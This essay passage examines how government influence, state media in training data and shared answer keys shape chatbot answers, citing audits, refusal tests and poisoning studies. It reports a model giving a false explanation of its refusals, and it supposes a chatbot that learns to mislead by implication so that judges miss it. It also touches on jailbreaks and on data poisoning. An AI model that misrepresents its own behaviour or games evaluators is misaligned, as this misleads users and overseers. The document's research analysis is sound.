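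The Board also asked models for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether to support a government, and they refused 41% of these requests for both groups of countries. The Board counted an answer that presented both sides equally as a refusal, although such an answer may be the best one to a question of values.

The reasons models give for refusing can be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and four of five against Turkey's president, at one point claiming that its rule applied to any political figure "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, so the model may not have been lying, but its claim would still have misled a user who believed it.

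### Answers that vary by country

Online maps have long shown different borders and place names to different users. India, Pakistan and China each govern part of Kashmir. Google Maps shows dashed lines there to users in most of the world, but shows users in India a solid border around all the territory India claims. Indian law punishes publishers whose maps don't match the official ones. Since 2025, Google Maps has also shown "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to most others.

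One can test whether such differences are harmless by writing out each answer with its context and checking whether all of them could be true together. The legal age for buying alcohol is 18 in Britain and 21 in the United States, so a model should give users in the two countries different answers. The gulf's names also pass this test, because each government decides what its own agencies call the gulf.

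A map that shows users in Delhi all of Kashmir inside India is accurate only if its border means "India claims this area". A user in Delhi who takes it to mean "India governs this area" has learned something false, while a user in London sees that the border is disputed. A model has more room for words than a map does, so it can tell both users that India claims all of Kashmir and that Pakistan and China govern parts of it.

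OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly lets personal settings change the tone of an answer but not the facts. Differences in emphasis can still matter. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT in English and Chinese whether China is a democracy. In English it replied that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. Both answers can be true, but they leave readers with different impressions. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots' answers.

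Sometimes the law in one country forbids the accurate answer. The company can then withhold the answer there and explain why, or have the model assert the official version. Only the second option requires a false statement. Social media companies already block some posts only in the country whose law forbids them. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users which restriction affected an answer and which country it came from. A user in Bangkok would then at least know to look elsewhere. In the Board's tests, Gemini 3 Pro refused a request from Australia to write a flyer about Thailand's king, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply in Australia.

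## What goes wrong when one authority's version becomes the answer key

Governments can affect models built abroad without passing any law. Developers everywhere train on text from the open web, and some governments write or approve much of the web text about themselves. A developer who uses that text trains the model partly on a government's official version, even without having chosen that version as the standard of truth.

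Researchers have measured this kind of influence, but the case for some other dangers, such as politicians taking over the bodies that judge whether AI is truthful, is still based mostly on argument.

### Influence without an order

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how state media affect models' answers across six studies. For the work on China, they collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

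| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched 189 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long overlaps with these articles | 3.1 million pages matched (1.64%), about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the articles | Models completed 3% to almost 10% of them, at least as often as phrases from ordinary Chinese web text |
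| 3 | Trained Llama 2, an openly available model, further on scripted news | After 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English | Human raters found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time |
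| 5 | Repeated this with real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party | Every model was again more favourable in Chinese |
| 6 | Compared answers in English and the national language for 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers | The less free a country's press, the more its own language favoured its government |

In the first study, between 3% and 24% of the pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions were matches, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of all matching pages came from a known government or news site. Most of the wording had spread to other sites, so a developer who blocked official sites would still have trained on it.

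The third study is the closest to a direct test, because the researchers controlled the model's training text. They also trained copies of it on unscripted state-controlled news and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three kinds of text made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. However, Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely this experiment resembles commercial training.

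The other studies leave more room for innocent explanations. People who write in Chinese may think better of China, for example. The fourth study partly addressed this by including questions that weren't about China, and on those, raters chose the Chinese answer only about half the time. The sixth study is correlational, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and base their case on all six together.

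The language of a question can also change the answer without any censorship. *Same question, different history* (2026) looks at disputes over who invented a technology and finds that models favour different national accounts in different languages. A pupil who asks about early flight may read about the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont in Portuguese but not in English. The effect varied widely between models, which suggests that developers could reduce it.

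The six studies measure how favourable an answer is, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies influence models too. That influence is useful, because a country's health authority sets its vaccine schedule, and a model should report that schedule correctly.

The published audits used older models, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on newer ones. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers in the national language was −0.89. The newer models also completed state-media phrases far more often than the older ones had.

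### Political capture

Evans and colleagues warned of political capture, which could turn the institutions that judge AI truthfulness into tools of propaganda or censorship. If many developers train on one institution's verdicts, whoever appoints its staff can affect what millions of people read. A government or company therefore gains more from controlling the institution as more developers rely on it.

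Evans and colleagues treated capture as a risk, but a critic of the proposal expected it by default, because control over what AI may say is extremely valuable and usually goes to the powerful. The critic added that somebody controls even a body we trust, and that people with other principles have no reason to accept our choice of who controls it.

Nobody has measured the risk that an institution with this much power over models would be captured, because no institution has that power yet. Capture isn't inevitable, since many courts and statistics offices have stayed independent for decades. But the CDC's large scientific staff didn't prevent one health secretary from having its page on vaccines and autism rewritten.

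A standard can also become too rigid without anyone misusing it. If an institution had ruled in April 2020 that Covid-19 was not airborne, and treated its rulings as binding, it might have kept marking the right answer wrong for years. Evans and colleagues suggested that adjudicators shouldn't rely strongly on precedent, that AI systems should be free to propose alternative theories, and that standards for AI shouldn't lead to limits on human speech. They also preferred rules that apply only to egregious falsehoods.

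These remedies work better against hardening than against capture. Weak precedent would have helped correct the WHO's mistake, but it would also make a well-supported verdict easier for a new minister to reverse. An institution could guard against both problems by requiring anyone who wants to change a verdict to cite new evidence or a specific error in the old reasoning. The health department announced no new finding when it changed the CDC's page, so under this rule it would have had to show where the earlier reasoning went wrong.

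### Training for what judges accept

A standard can distort training even if its judges are honest. The same critic argued that a standard for truthful AI tests for credible AI, meaning AI whose statements the judges accept. Training then improves truthfulness only as far as the judges can tell true statements from false ones.

Suppose a sales chatbot misleads 100 customers a week, 80 with false statements that the judges would catch and 20 by implication, which they would miss. If training removes the 80 and changes nothing else, it does a lot of good. But misleading customers still brings in sales, so the chatbot may learn to rely more on implication. If 40 of the 80 cases return in that form, it misleads 60 customers a week and the judges find no fault. If customers also become twice as likely to act on what a certified chatbot tells them, those 60 cases do as much harm as 120 would have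 before, which is more than the original 100.

An official answer key adds a particular blind spot, because an authority is unlikely to penalise omissions that suit it.

The critic also worried about falsehoods that almost everyone wants to believe. If 95% of people hold such a belief and hate hearing it questioned, a company whose model denies it will face a public outcry, and the judges may well share the belief. A model trained to affirm the belief and to be consistent would need further false beliefs to support it.

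These are arguments rather than measurements, and they don't show that standards are useless. Every exam tests what the examiners will accept, but students still learn the subject. When outsiders can easily check the answers, as with arithmetic or the date of an election, the credible answer is usually the true one. The danger is greatest when only the authority can see the evidence.

### A censor's toolkit

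*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that methods for making models safe work just as well for censorship. Alignment research tries to make AI behave as people intend, and those people may include government officials who want to hide a massacre. The technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing history.

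The methods for making a model repeat an authority's version differ in cost and in how deeply they change the model. Filtering the training text costs the most but goes deepest, because a model can't repeat what it never learned. Training an existing model on chosen preferences or written principles is cheaper, though users can sometimes get around it. Hidden instructions and output filters cost the least, and a company can change them almost at once, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

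China provides the strongest evidence that governments already use these methods. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi with a refusal. Their example of Grok's posts about South Africa is weaker because they attribute the posts to deliberate realignment to promote Musk's agenda, whereas xAI blamed an unauthorised change.

People know when a government bans a model, but they may not notice when a permitted one reframes its answers. Governments may therefore have a use for alignment methods even though they can simply ban a model.

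A better reply is that the same research helps people expose censorship, as Casademunt and colleagues did with methods for eliciting honest answers. If alignment research stopped, auditors would get no new tools of this kind, but censors would keep their existing filters. Ball and Hackemann don't want the research to stop either, because unsafe models can harm users and help criminals.

Their warning applies most clearly to work on preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Some people see jailbreaks as a safeguard for users under censorship, much like software that gets past blocked websites. Training that stops every attempt to get a model's help with a bomb may also stop every attempt to get it to describe what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989.

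### Errors that spread and stay

Suppose each of five models gets 5% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, comparing their answers will almost always reveal a mistake, because the chance that the other four are also wrong on that question is about 6 in a million (0.05⁴). If all five learned from one answer key that is wrong on 5% of questions, they are just as accurate, but comparing their answers reveals none of the key's errors.

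The errors can also reach developers who never used the key, through distillation (training one model on another's answers) or synthetic data (text that a model writes for training). DeepSeek, for example, has released a model that it made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on text from a larger DeepSeek model. A false official claim in the larger model could pass to the smaller one, and then to anything built on it.

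*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that about two thirds of planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived when a model rewrote the text as synthetic data. If every rewriting kept two thirds, only about 30% would remain after three rounds, so rewriting alone would dilute an error. A shared answer key prevents that dilution, because every model trained on it gets the whole error again.

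Correcting the answer key later may not fully correct the models trained on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false information about capital cities and had them play a card game in which the right choice depended on the facts. After 1,000 false examples, the models gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time, but their false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true information. Later training on true information restored the fact but not the decisions that depended on it. By analogy, a model corrected about airborne spread might answer questions about it correctly and still give advice that ignores ventilation.

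John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument for letting people challenge accepted views. Mill wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". A suppressed opinion may be wholly or partly true, and an authority that suppresses it removes the means of finding out. Even if the official view is right, people who never hear it challenged don't learn the reasons for it.

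Mill accepted that governments have to act on their best judgment, but argued that we are entitled to rely on a belief because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has. By this reasoning, even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

Training a model on an answer key doesn't stop people from publishing evidence that the key is wrong, so Mill's argument against silencing people doesn't count against every answer key. But if most readers got their information from models trained on the key, they might never see that evidence, and journalists who used the same models to check a claim would get the official answer back. No one knows how much dissent would disappear this way.

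### If nobody sets a standard

A model trained on the web without any standard of truth may learn most from whoever publishes most, and Mill's defence of open discussion doesn't imply that the most prolific publisher is right. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a European language model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to attract human readers.

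Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit run that April, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and scoring rules. In the audit's own test of four chatbots, 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited the network. Most of these citations came in answers to obscure questions that reliable sources hadn't covered, and the audit blamed such gaps, or "data voids", rather than deliberate manipulation.

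The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, whether it means to influence chatbots or not.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard ran a broader test in July 2026, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true (for example, why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled). Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories in about three quarters of their answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). For search engines, the relevant links on the first page offered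 only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%).

One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may explain part of that gap. The short AI summaries above search results did worse than the links, though Google objected that the questions were unlike what people normally ask. NPR scored every answer against NewsGuard's fact checks, so this test of resistance to official falsehoods depended on one organisation's answer key. That probably matters little for questions such as who shelled a monastery.

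Other evaluators have reported very different failure rates. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard audit in two languages. *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (Mediaweek, 2026) reports that NewsGuard also tested Chinese chatbots. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a study by another evaluator, Forum AI.

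| What the evaluators tested | What counted as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 chatbots, claims from the Pravda network, April 2025 | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| 6 chatbots, foreign propaganda in English, July 2026 | Not challenging the story at all | 7% |
| 11 chatbots, pro-China claims, July 2026 | Repeating the claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| 7 Chinese chatbots, pro-China claims, August 2026 | Not debunking the claim | 53% |
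| 4 chatbots, questions about elections, May 2026 | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The last figure is high partly because an answer could fail because of a single poor source. Only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Lin and Blachez also found stock propaganda phrases, such as a description of Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China", in 7% of English answers and 18% of Mandarin ones. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims more often in English than in Mandarin, so language isn't the only cause.

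The supply of reliable text matters too. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, which would explain some of the difference.

Reliable publishers are meanwhile withdrawing from the data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined state media in web text that developers use for training. In English, outlets under government editorial control produced 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. That share rose mainly because independent public broadcasters fell from 0.22% of all pages to about 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, so state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues think the recent drop is largely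 due to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages.

The shares are much higher in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur, where state media supply 17.8% of the text. State media can also affect a model after training. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult about territorial disputes, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. Articles in English, aimed at foreigners, had the strongest effect.

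### Safeguards

Developers can leave out sources known for propaganda, as TildeOpen's makers did when they removed sites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. But in *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) compared a blocklist with human judgments of search results and found that the list missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too. Language models that read each document did better, though the weaker ones often mistook discussion of a claim for support. A sanctions list is also a government's decision, so a developer who uses one adopts an official position on which sources to trust.

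If an evaluator publishes the answer key with the sources for each entry, outsiders can find its errors. The entry for India's Covid toll could list the confirmed count, the range of excess-death estimates, the registration data behind them and the definition each figure uses. But developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, so the evaluator could keep current questions secret and publish them with the scoring rules once they are out of use. The law can also require disclosure to regulators, as the EU's AI Act does for training methods and data, but this helps less if the government is distorting the answers.

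Every entry in an answer key also needs a date. Li and colleagues used labels from 2025, the year their source reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Applied to earlier years, the new label counts 58.3% of the American state-media pages in English as controlled, while the old labels would count none. The overall trend holds with labels from 2022, which still give a rise from 33% to 82%. If an answer key kept old verdicts, with the date and reason for each change, people could check whether a verdict changed because of new evidence or because a new minister took office.

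Several evaluators are better than one if they work independently. If three evaluators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the vote is right only 90% of the time. NPR's and NewsGuard's tests aren't independent checks of each other, because both used NewsGuard's fact checks. Evaluators also need to publish their separate verdicts, since a majority vote hides disagreement that might reveal an error. Ball and Hackemann also want a variety of competing models, which would help only if the models didn't share an answer key.

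An appeal procedure would let people contest an entry and require a reasoned reply by a fixed date. The panel hearing appeals should not answer to whoever wrote the entry. Otherwise, the health secretary could have judged complaints about the CDC's page. A government could also overwhelm the panel with appeals. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* mentions a pro-Russian campaign that flooded fact-checkers with requests to debunk stories. Requiring new evidence with each appeal would limit the number, but people without money or access to records would find it hardest to provide.

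A trainer can also test whether a model's answers depend on an authority's name rather than its reliability. The trainer gives the model the same claim and evidence twice, attributed once to India's health ministry and once to Pakistan's, and compares how likely the model rates the claim to be true each time. A difference isn't necessarily bias, because one ministry may have a better record, so the trainer can supply the same fictional track record under both names. Repeating the test in several languages would also show whether the model defers to a government mainly in that government's language.

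Replacing one authority's name with another's in a question can't expose an error that both authorities share. In March 2020, replacing the WHO with the CDC in a question about airborne spread would have made little difference, because the CDC also attributed most infections to larger droplets. Someone had to study how the virus moved through air to find that error.
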